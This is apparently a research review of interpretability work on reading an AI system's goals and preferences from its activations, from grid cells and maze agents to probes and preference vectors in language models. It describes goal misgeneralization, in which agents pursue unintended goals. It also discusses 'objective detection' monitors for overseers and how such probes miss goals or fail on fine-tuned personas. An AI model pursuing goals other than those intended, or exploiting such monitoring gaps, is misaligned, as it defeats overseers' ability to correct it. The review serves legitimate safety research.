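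Both answers matter equally to the output, and the network computes each from this layer with one weighted sum. But a plot of the first few principal components shows clear clusters for the easy question and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who tried to infer the network's training task from this plot would find only the easy question.

Guessing an unknown network's objective from the known networks it resembles could easily give the wrong answer. Judged by its similarity table, the network trained on both questions looked very much like one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained on several hard questions even resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other.

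Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the variation. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest of the gap comes largely from the number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. To compute XOR, one hidden neuron could detect "the first input but not the second" and another "the second but not the first". Another network could use one neuron to detect "at least one" and another to detect "both". The first pair of neurons responds identically to 00 and 11, and the second pair responds identically to 01 and 10, so neither code can be converted into the other. A large network can mix several such codes, which spreads the feature over many directions, and two networks may mix them differently.

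Lampinen and colleagues report that the imbalance generally persists with weight decay, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and different optimizers, and that it also appears in transformers and convolutional networks. This limits how much the results on weight decay can help. According to those results, each essential feature gets a weight in line with its contribution to the output, but a hard question may depend on many features that each contribute a little. Even a unique geometry can therefore make one of two equally important tasks look minor.

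Ignoring the amount of variation wouldn't work either. The network in this experiment has only two outputs, so variation in all but at most two directions of its last hidden layer has no effect on its answers.

In principle, a system's activations could hide its computation entirely. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is also encrypted, so someone without the key would see no useful structure. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason networks don't learn anything like it.

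### A statistic that misses an ability

In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether measures of spread like the effective rank predict what a model can do. They gave 26 image models a picture of simple shapes and compared its embedding with those of several other pictures, only one of which had the same shapes in the same positions. The colours were always different, so matching colours couldn't help.

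Barlow Twins, trained to keep the components of its embeddings uncorrelated, chose the right picture 44.6% of the time. A version of CLIP, trained to match images with captions, did so 13.8% of the time. In both models, 91% of the variation in the embeddings of ordinary photographs lay outside the first principal component. Across all 26 models, the correlation between this percentage and accuracy was 0.11, and two other measures of spread predicted accuracy no better.

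Guessing would score 25%, and 21 of the models scored below that. Their embeddings must often have been closer to a wrong picture, such as one with the right shapes in the wrong places, than to the right one. The test therefore measures only what similarity between embeddings reflects, not everything the embeddings contain.

A better predictor was how a model's embedding responds to small changes in the image. The *Jacobian* is the table of these responses, and its singular values $\sigma_i$ give their strengths along separate directions. Chung and Kim counted the number of directions in which the model responds appreciably as

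$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

This number had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The three most accurate models were the only ones with an older architecture called ResNet-50, so the architecture could explain some of the correlation. But on a separate test with natural images, the correlation was also 0.69 among 13 versions of CLIP, none of them a ResNet.

Chung and Kim argue that the training objective explains the differences, because the objectives of Barlow Twins and a similar model, VICReg, act directly on these responses. Both models scored 28.8 on the new measure, but SwAV, which learned by clustering images, scored 29.9, so a high score doesn't identify the objective. The comparison still suggests that looking only at the layout of a model's embeddings can miss differences in how the embeddings change.

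### Grid cells

The longest-running test of the inference from geometry to objective comes from neuroscience. In 2005, researchers reported cells in rat brains that each fire at many places in a room, arranged in a regular hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists soon suspected that these *grid cells* support *path integration*, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. One way to test this was to train recurrent networks on path integration and see whether they developed grid cells too. If they did, the brain was probably solving the same problem.

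Several groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues stated in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) that these cells are hexagonal if the network's activations can't be negative.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete had already challenged earlier versions of this claim. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the optimizer and many other settings. Most learned to track the position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed even one hidden unit that scored high enough to count as grid-like.

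What made the difference was the form in which the networks had to give their answer. None of the networks that had to output coordinates developed grid cells. The successful ones had to output the activity of simulated *place cells*, which each respond around one spot, and the response had to have a particular shape, with a bump of excitation in the middle and a ring of inhibition around it. If we treat the bump and the surround as Gaussians of equal total weight, with widths $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I > \sigma_E$, the strength of this target at spatial frequency $k$ is proportional to

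$$e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

The two terms cancel at $k=0$ and both vanish at high frequencies, so the strength peaks in between. Training fills the hidden layer with the target's strongest waves, so the pattern there repeats at a regular spacing. When activations can't be negative, the waves tend to combine into a hexagonal lattice. Without the surround, only the first term remains, and it peaks at $k=0$, so there is no repeating pattern.

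This explanation builds on Sorscher and colleagues' theory, so the two sides agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about what it explains. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the researchers had built the lattice into the target. Widening the bump increased the lattice spacing, so the researchers had set the spacing rather than predicted it. When the place cells' bumps varied in size and number, as in real brains, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

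*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from the opposing side's own work. Simple networks trained only to reproduce the same place-cell targets also developed lattices, although they received no information about movement. Hexagonal lattices can therefore appear in these models without path integration, and networks that do learn path integration usually don't develop them.

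The researchers whom Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised replied that their theory already covered these results, and released code in which Gaussian targets without a surround produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a different architecture with a high dropout rate. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices but not the ability to track position. A companion paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

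The dispute also covered a comparison with brains. Another group had found that activations from networks of this kind predicted recordings from mice nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested that this was partly because the activations varied in many directions, which gives a regression more independent signals to combine. They found that networks with higher-dimensional activity predicted the recordings better. They call this evidence preliminary, but a similar pattern has since appeared in studies of vision and hearing. A good match between a network and a brain may therefore be weak evidence that they share an objective.

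### What survives of the grid-cell argument

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review this literature in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* and conclude that grid cells are for path integration, though hexagons are not the best evidence for it. They don't consider the networks' need for particular settings a fatal problem, since the brain could use those settings. They are more troubled that nobody has observed place cells with the required surround.

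A better clue is how grid cells relate to one another. Grid cells come in groups called *modules*, in which the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted by different amounts. This is inefficient if the only aim is to encode position, because every cell in the module responds the same way at places one lattice period apart. Models that optimise only the encoding of position can produce hexagonal lattices, but those of different cells are typically rotated by about 30° relative to each other.

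For path integration, the shifted copies are useful. If a particular cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to activate is the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. One way to write this requirement is

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the activity at position $x$ and the matrix $W$ depends on the step $\Delta x$ but not on the position. Adding a requirement of this kind to the models lines up the lattices.

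Dorrell and Whittington then computed the best code under different assumptions. With a linear measure of how well the code separates positions, moving two positions apart keeps earning credit even if they are already easy to tell apart. With a nonlinear measure, it stops earning credit once they are far enough apart. When neurons are scarce and activity can't be negative, the best codes are these:

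| Measure of separation | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing spots | Several modules of grid cells |

Real animals have several modules, which matches only one of the four combinations. This is close to the kind of inference researchers hoped to make in the early studies, but it works only when neurons are scarce. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are the best code in all four cases, and the geometry no longer reveals whether path integration was part of the objective. The same could happen in large networks, because they often have spare capacity.

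This account calls for caution because researchers chose its assumptions after twenty years of studying grid cells, so it explains a known result instead of predicting a new one. Dorrell also helped develop one of only two models that the review credits with producing several modules as the best solution. The other came from a team led by Schaeffer, which suggests that the two camps are now closer than their papers' titles imply. No model yet reproduces all the basic facts the review lists, which include a second type of grid cell that also responds to the direction an animal is facing.

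### Using interventions to separate the possibilities

Experiments suggest that the shape of a grid-cell lattice can't show whether a system relies on it to track position. When researchers removed a type of receptor from the region of the mouse brain that contains the grid cells, the grid cells lost their regular firing, other position-sensitive cells kept theirs, and the mice became worse at path integration. Standard recurrent networks trained on path integration develop similar lattices, but Dorrell and Whittington report that these networks track position with cells that fire in parallel bands and can do so without their grid cells.

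Some interventions also correct for the size of a feature. In the longitude example, deleting the longitude direction removes longitude from the output of both the original and the stretched network, correctly showing that they depend equally on it. But pushing the activation by 1 unit along that direction moves the output by 1 in the original network and by only 0.1 in the stretched one. Anyone comparing steering effects should therefore scale each push to the normal variation along its direction.

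Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same tools that favour easy features. An experiment can confirm that the easy feature matters without anyone noticing the hard one. A strong intervention may even override the other features that contribute to an answer, making the chosen one look like the whole mechanism. They recommend starting from a thorough description of the system's behaviour and looking for what the known features don't explain. In their network, deleting the easy feature would leave the answers to the hard question largely intact, which would show that the account was incomplete.

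## Can an agent's activations show which goal it is pursuing?

When developers train an agent with rewards, they know the training objective but not which goal the agent will learn from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a simulated mouse by rewarding it for reaching cheese, which was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still heads for that corner. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than what earned the reward.

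More varied training reduces the problem. As the researchers enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, the mouse went to the cheese more often, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The learned goal can also be an object. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for using keys to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it could use.

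### Eleven channels for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the network inside one of these mice, which had trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They first ran it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze helps determine which one it pursues.

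About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that lines up with the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that are active where the cheese is. On its own, this map shows only that the network registers the cheese, which is in its input image. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would need the same map. The map also isn't enough to predict which goal the mouse will follow, since this mouse fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes.

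Mini and colleagues also replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, and a little through something else. The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a spot with no cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and ran to that spot, which a mouse that avoided cheese would not have approached.

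The edits gave only partial control over the mouse. They worked less well for spots far from its usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese at a spot attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

They also subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, which made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, so it may have changed what the mouse perceives rather than its desire for cheese. If the network uses the cheese's position only to run towards it, there may be no way to separate perceiving the cheese from wanting it. For the corner, they made a similar vector by comparing activations in mazes whose top-right point was higher or lower. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting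 it didn't keep the mouse away, and they did not identify a set of channels for this goal.

### Goals left over from earlier training

The mouse had only one stage of training, while modern language models go through several. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Most had two stages, usually with a different object in each. The researchers then gave the agents pairs of objects to choose between and summarised each agent's choices with one score $s$ per object:

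$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had never seen two objects at once in training, so their choices might not have been this consistent.

The scores also depended on the agents' training history. Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second, and reversing the two stages could change their final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only an agent's latest training objective would therefore miss part of what it pursues. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so it's hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will pick up. This study measured only behaviour. The next section covers research that looked for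 a similar scale of preferences in the activations of chat models.

### A plan is not a goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban and whose activations keep the layout of the board. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

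Much of this might be easy to predict from the board, so the researchers fitted the same probes to the board itself as a baseline. The probes on the network's activations did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the probes' input helped the baseline a lot but the network's probes hardly at all, which suggests that the network had already brought the relevant information to each square. Drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate.

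To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its vector for a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81%. With random vectors, the figures were 28 to 34% and 4 to 31%.

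An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, so after a successful edit the boxes ended up on the same targets by a longer route. These edits changed the agent's plan but not its goal. Reading a plan doesn't identify the goal either. If a target is in a corner, a route that takes a box there fits both an agent whose goal is to put boxes on targets and one whose goal is to put them in corners. Reading plans in many levels would narrow down the possible goals in the same way as watching the agent play those levels, except that the plan is visible before the agent acts.

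Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plan in individual channels of a similar network, without using probes. They labelled 59 of its 96 channels as holding parts of paths. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

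Eight other channels mostly mark the targets, much as the mouse's channels mark cheese. The network builds its plan outward from the targets because its fixed weights add the last steps of a path next to any target in the image. If this network has a goal, the goal is arguably in these weights, since they make paths end at targets. The activations show where the targets are and how the boxes will get there, but not why the network treats those squares as destinations.

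### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moves through mazes written as text. The prompt marks the destination with a G and tells the model to reach it in as few steps as possible. The model reasons in writing and then gives one move. The researchers probed its activations just before and just after this reasoning. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows up with the same model in a maze with a locked door and a key.

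| What the probe predicts | Study | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | Arghal and colleagues | 75% | 60% |
| Steps to the goal, average error | Arghal and colleagues | 3.16 | 2.67 |
| Next move | Arghal and colleagues | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Agent's exact square | Okcu and colleagues | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Agent's square, to within one step | Okcu and colleagues | 95.5% | 60.8% |

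Before the model reasons, its activations contain an approximate map that places the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe decodes this map with 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for a small nonlinear probe. After reasoning, the map is harder to decode and the next move is easier to decode. The improvement in decoding the distance to the goal is less certain than the table suggests, because the same nonlinear probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.40 to 0.36.

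Arghal and colleagues then found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map decoded from the model's activations. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The result needs a comparison with maps that are wrong at random, because two of the four moves in an open grid are often equally good, so many mistakes would be right even on a random map. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real maze slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 83%).

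Okcu and colleagues made a similar comparison using values inferred from the model's choices. Let $q$ be the decoded probabilities over states, $T(s,a)$ the state that move $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $g$ the inferred value of a state. The *belief–action gap* is the value the model gives up by choosing $a$ instead of the best move given its beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

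The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded location became less precise. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the inferred values separately for each stage, so the two gaps aren't strictly on the same scale.

Interventions on activations gave mostly negative results. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a maze where they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while patching all layers at once always did. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations had limited effect, but replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected it. The model seems to hold many copies of the information, and a probe can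 read one that isn't enough to control the answer.

Locating the G is also a weak test of goal detection, because the prompt already includes its position and what to do about it. The mazes with a key but no door to unlock come closer to a good test. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. They found this tendency by watching the model's behaviour, so a better test would be to probe its activations for the key's position and see whether that position is easier to decode when the model is about to take the detour.

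### Reading the next step from a to-do list

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) had more success with interventions in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model for writing code, a list of two to four operations to implement in order, such as checking for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next operation. When they inserted this output into a separate run of the model and asked what was happening, the model described the operation correctly more than 90% of the time, starting with output taken three tokens before the code for the operation began. When they inserted the output while the model was writing a program in another language, the model wrote the same operation in that language about 87% of the time. The output therefore represents which operation to perform, independently of the particular tokens that implement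 it.

The model seems to keep rereading the list as it writes rather than storing this goal. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the other list's next operation about 94% of the time. Blocking the original 122 heads from reading the prompt made little difference, but blocking all 250 sharply reduced the model's success, another sign of redundancy.

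A goal the model learned in training wouldn't be on any list in the prompt. The only evidence about such goals comes from a few examples with a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. This fine-tuning makes it give bad advice on other subjects too. Just before it answered someone fed up with their husband, the heads' output described advice to end the relationship, while the output of the original model's heads described something milder. The researchers note that these descriptions don't always match what the model goes on to write.

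### Many rewards fit one policy

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and its basic difficulty has been known since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described it in 2000. List the reward of each state in $R$, and let $\gamma$, a number below 1, discount later rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the same probabilities for always taking action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

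$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

The expression $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives each state's value, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for any policy. If $R$ meets it, so do $2R$ and $R$ with the same constant added to every state.

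Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction made by Amin and Singh in 2016. Some rewards, such as $R$ and $2R$, lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, so confusing them does no harm. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the environments seen so far, as "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" did in training, and a new environment can distinguish them, as moving the cheese did. Arghal and colleagues note that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal this way, but only by assuming that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, assumptions that don't hold for language models.

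Some agents have a *critic*, a part that estimates the value of each situation and helps train the part that chooses actions. Its estimates can be a misleading guide to the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic gave its highest values near the wall, whether or not there was a coin. Those values would lead one to expect the agent to stop there, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

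### Weights and activations

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goals can't be measured objectively. As part of their case, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

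This is weak evidence about activations, because raw weights are an unusually hard input. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million possible orders, and a classifier trained on 1,000 networks has only 1,000 examples from which to learn that the order is irrelevant. With activations, researchers can collect thousands of examples from one network by varying its inputs, such as by moving the cheese while keeping the maze the same. They can also fit a separate probe to each network, so that the order of the neurons no longer matters. It would matter again if they pooled the activations of many networks into one probe.

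Colognese (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, tried the approach with separate probes on three networks of the same design. One was trained with cheese placed across a large region and reliably went to the cheese, one was trained with cheese only in the corner square and went to the corner, and one had random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese best in the network that pursued it. In that same network, they located a red gem, which it was not trained to seek, about as poorly as in the random network. So activations on chosen inputs can distinguish between two learned goals, at least when researchers have one network for each goal and a good idea of what the goals might be.

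Rajcic and Søgaard's other arguments are harder to answer. The same behaviour can fit goals at many levels of detail, such as wanting this cheese, any cheese, or anything yellow, and a mouse might look for cheese while registering only that it is yellow. The agent that chose the yellow gem is a practical example. Until it met a yellow thing that wasn't a line, there may have been no fact about whether it had learned to seek yellow lines or yellow things. But it would be enough for a developer to predict which way the agent will turn at the next fork, even without the one correct description of its goal.

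### What objective detection would need

Colognese's experiment was a first step towards *objective detection*, a proposed check on AI systems during training and use. He defines an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions that lead to its target. A maze agent needs the target's current location to choose a path, so this location should be readable from the activations where the agent selects its actions. An overseer would probe for the locations of possible targets and stop the system if the wrong target's location stood out. An earlier post, *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, considers whether a perfect version of this method would be enough to solve the alignment problem.

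The current version works only if the overseer already has a list of possible goals. It can't tell whether an agent is seeking a target or avoiding it, since both require the target's location. It also failed on the maze's best-known goal, reaching the top-right corner, because the corner's location could be read from the activations of every network Colognese tried. The corner doesn't move relative to the maze, so an agent may be able to head for it using fixed weights, without representing it as a target.

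Colognese originally treated probe scores as a measure of how much information a layer holds about the target. A reader pointed out that no layer can hold more information about the cheese than the image does, so a probe measures only how easy that information is to use. The scores therefore need a baseline, such as a random network or the image itself. The method also needs a way to find the part of the network that selects actions. Colognese didn't have one and assumed this part was in the middle and later layers.

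Editing the activations could fill some of these gaps. Moving the mark for the cheese, as Mini and colleagues did, shows whether the mouse runs towards it or away from it, and whether that layer affects its choice. For an agent with several goals, the overseer would also have to predict which one wins in a given situation. For the mouse, the best evidence of this still comes from watching it in thousands of mazes. A convincing test would use agents whose goals the overseer doesn't know. The overseer would make predictions from inputs where all the candidate goals lead to the same behaviour, and only afterwards would those predictions be checked in mazes where the goals lead to different behaviour.

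## Do language models carry a readable scale of what they prefer?

One score per object was enough to predict most of the choices of Brown and Young's maze agents. Language models also choose fairly consistently, and researchers have looked for similar scores in their activations. Such a score may reflect a preference or a goal that the model pursues over time, but it may also be only an *estimate of success*, the chance that the model will get something right. For example, a chat model's activations might indicate a 90% chance of solving an algebra problem, yet the model might choose to write a poem when offered both tasks, and it might have no goal that lasts beyond either task.

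### From choices to numbers

Suppose a model chooses between writing a story, solving an equation and sorting a list. It picks the story over the equation 84% of the time, and the equation over the list 69% of the time. To turn such percentages into a scale, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give each option $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for choices that vary from one trial to the next. The gap between two options, measured against this variation, is

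$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set every variance to 1/2, which makes the square root 1. Since $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$, the story is 1 above the equation and the equation is 0.5 above the list. Only the differences matter, so we can put the list at 0, the equation at 0.5 and the story at 1.5. The scale predicts that the model will choose the story over the list 93% of the time, because $\Phi(1.5) = 0.93$. If the model usually chose the list instead, its preferences would form a cycle, so no three numbers could describe them.

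Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome alone, and in larger models these predictions matched the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

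These choices were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* made 20 models carry out the task they chose, and again the more capable models had fewer preference cycles. Several models strongly favoured one position in the list, and the study had to estimate and remove this bias.

A model can rank items consistently without being consistent about how much more one is worth than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it is a reason to be cautious about interpreting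 exact distances on a utility scale.

### A direction for preferred tasks

A probe that predicts utilities may only be detecting an option's topic. If a model usually prefers coding to legal questions, a probe could predict its preferences fairly well from the topic alone. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried to rule this out. They collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary chat requests, competition maths and harmful requests, and had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation at the end of a prompt containing only that task. They call the probe's direction the *preference vector*.

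On tasks left out of the fit, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left out whole topics, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. They also fitted a probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text as a vector. That probe predicted the utilities less well, and the gap widened on unseen topics. But the encoder has only 8 billion parameters, so some of the gap may be due to it being a weaker model.

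A better test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model to adopt and changed only the last sentence, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. Out of 50 tasks, the one about the changed interest showed the largest rise in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A probe that only matched topics would respond the same way to both versions.

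To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. At 6% of the activations' usual size, this made Gemma choose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on the range's exact limits. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported only a weak effect, so the effect evidently depends a great deal on the details of the intervention.

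Steering had almost no effect in Qwen, about 15 times less than in Gemma, although the probe was more accurate in Qwen. The Qwen result comes from a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and steering may work differently there because Qwen processes each token with only some of its components. So far, the evidence that a model's choices respond to this direction comes only from Gemma.

Even in Gemma, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues deleted the direction from every token. Oddly, deleting a random direction changed more of them, between 4 and 25%. The researchers suggest that many other directions contribute to the choice. So although the preference vector can override Gemma's choice between tasks, it isn't the only place where Gemma stores its preferences.

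### The scale follows the persona

Gilg and colleagues then gave the models a prompt describing a man who enjoys other people's suffering. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and filled in a reply that complied with each request. The table shows the average score at the end of the reply for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

| Probe | Normal assistant | "Evil" persona |
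|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones even though the probe had learned only from the normal assistant's choices. This suggests that the probe's direction represents how much the active persona favours a task. If it represented harmlessness, or whatever Gemma's developers had rewarded, harmful tasks should have kept their low scores. But in Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at either point, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank without reversing.

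The probe also weakly predicts the evil persona's choices. In Gemma, the evil persona's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the normal assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the assistant's preferences would correlate negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with them. Steering with the same vector worked on all six alternative personas, moving their choices from about 5% to 95% on average, and could make the evil persona choose a harmless task.

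Some researchers suspect that a single agent with preferences of its own lies behind all of a model's personas. If so, probes trained on different personas might err towards one common set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe erred mainly towards the persona it was trained on. After they allowed for this, the remaining errors most resembled the preferences of a mathematician persona, with the normal assistant and two others close behind. They conclude that there is no clear sign of preferences independent of the persona, though they could have missed some because they used seven personas and linear probes.

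A probe fitted to the normal model reads personas created by training less well than personas created by a prompt. After Qwen was fine-tuned into a sadist, the normal model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, although a new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71. On a smaller Llama model with eleven characters trained into its weights, the original probe carried over to some extent. Poor transfer is a serious problem for an overseer, who would want to fit a probe to a model known to behave well and then use it on one whose goals may have changed.

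A model can have a scale from pleasant to unpleasant that isn't specific to its own persona. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component of these directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But the model used the same directions for its own persona, users and characters in stories. Williams argues that current tests can't separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements and role-play.

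### Neurons that track expected success

While a model works through a maths problem, its chance of reaching the right answer goes up and down. Call this chance $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far. The change brought about by one more step is the *temporal-difference error*,

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as in the previous section. With $\gamma = 1$, a paragraph that raises the chance from 30% to 80% has an error of +0.5, and a slip that lowers it from 80% to 20% has an error of −0.6. In animals' brains, some neurons respond to the value of a situation, and dopamine neurons respond to rewards that are better or worse than expected.

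In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) borrowed these names for individual columns of a language model's activations. They trained small nonlinear probes to predict $V$ or $\delta$, then discarded the columns the probes weighted least. Fewer than 1% of the columns predicted nearly as well as all of them. They call the remaining columns *value neurons* and *dopamine neurons*.

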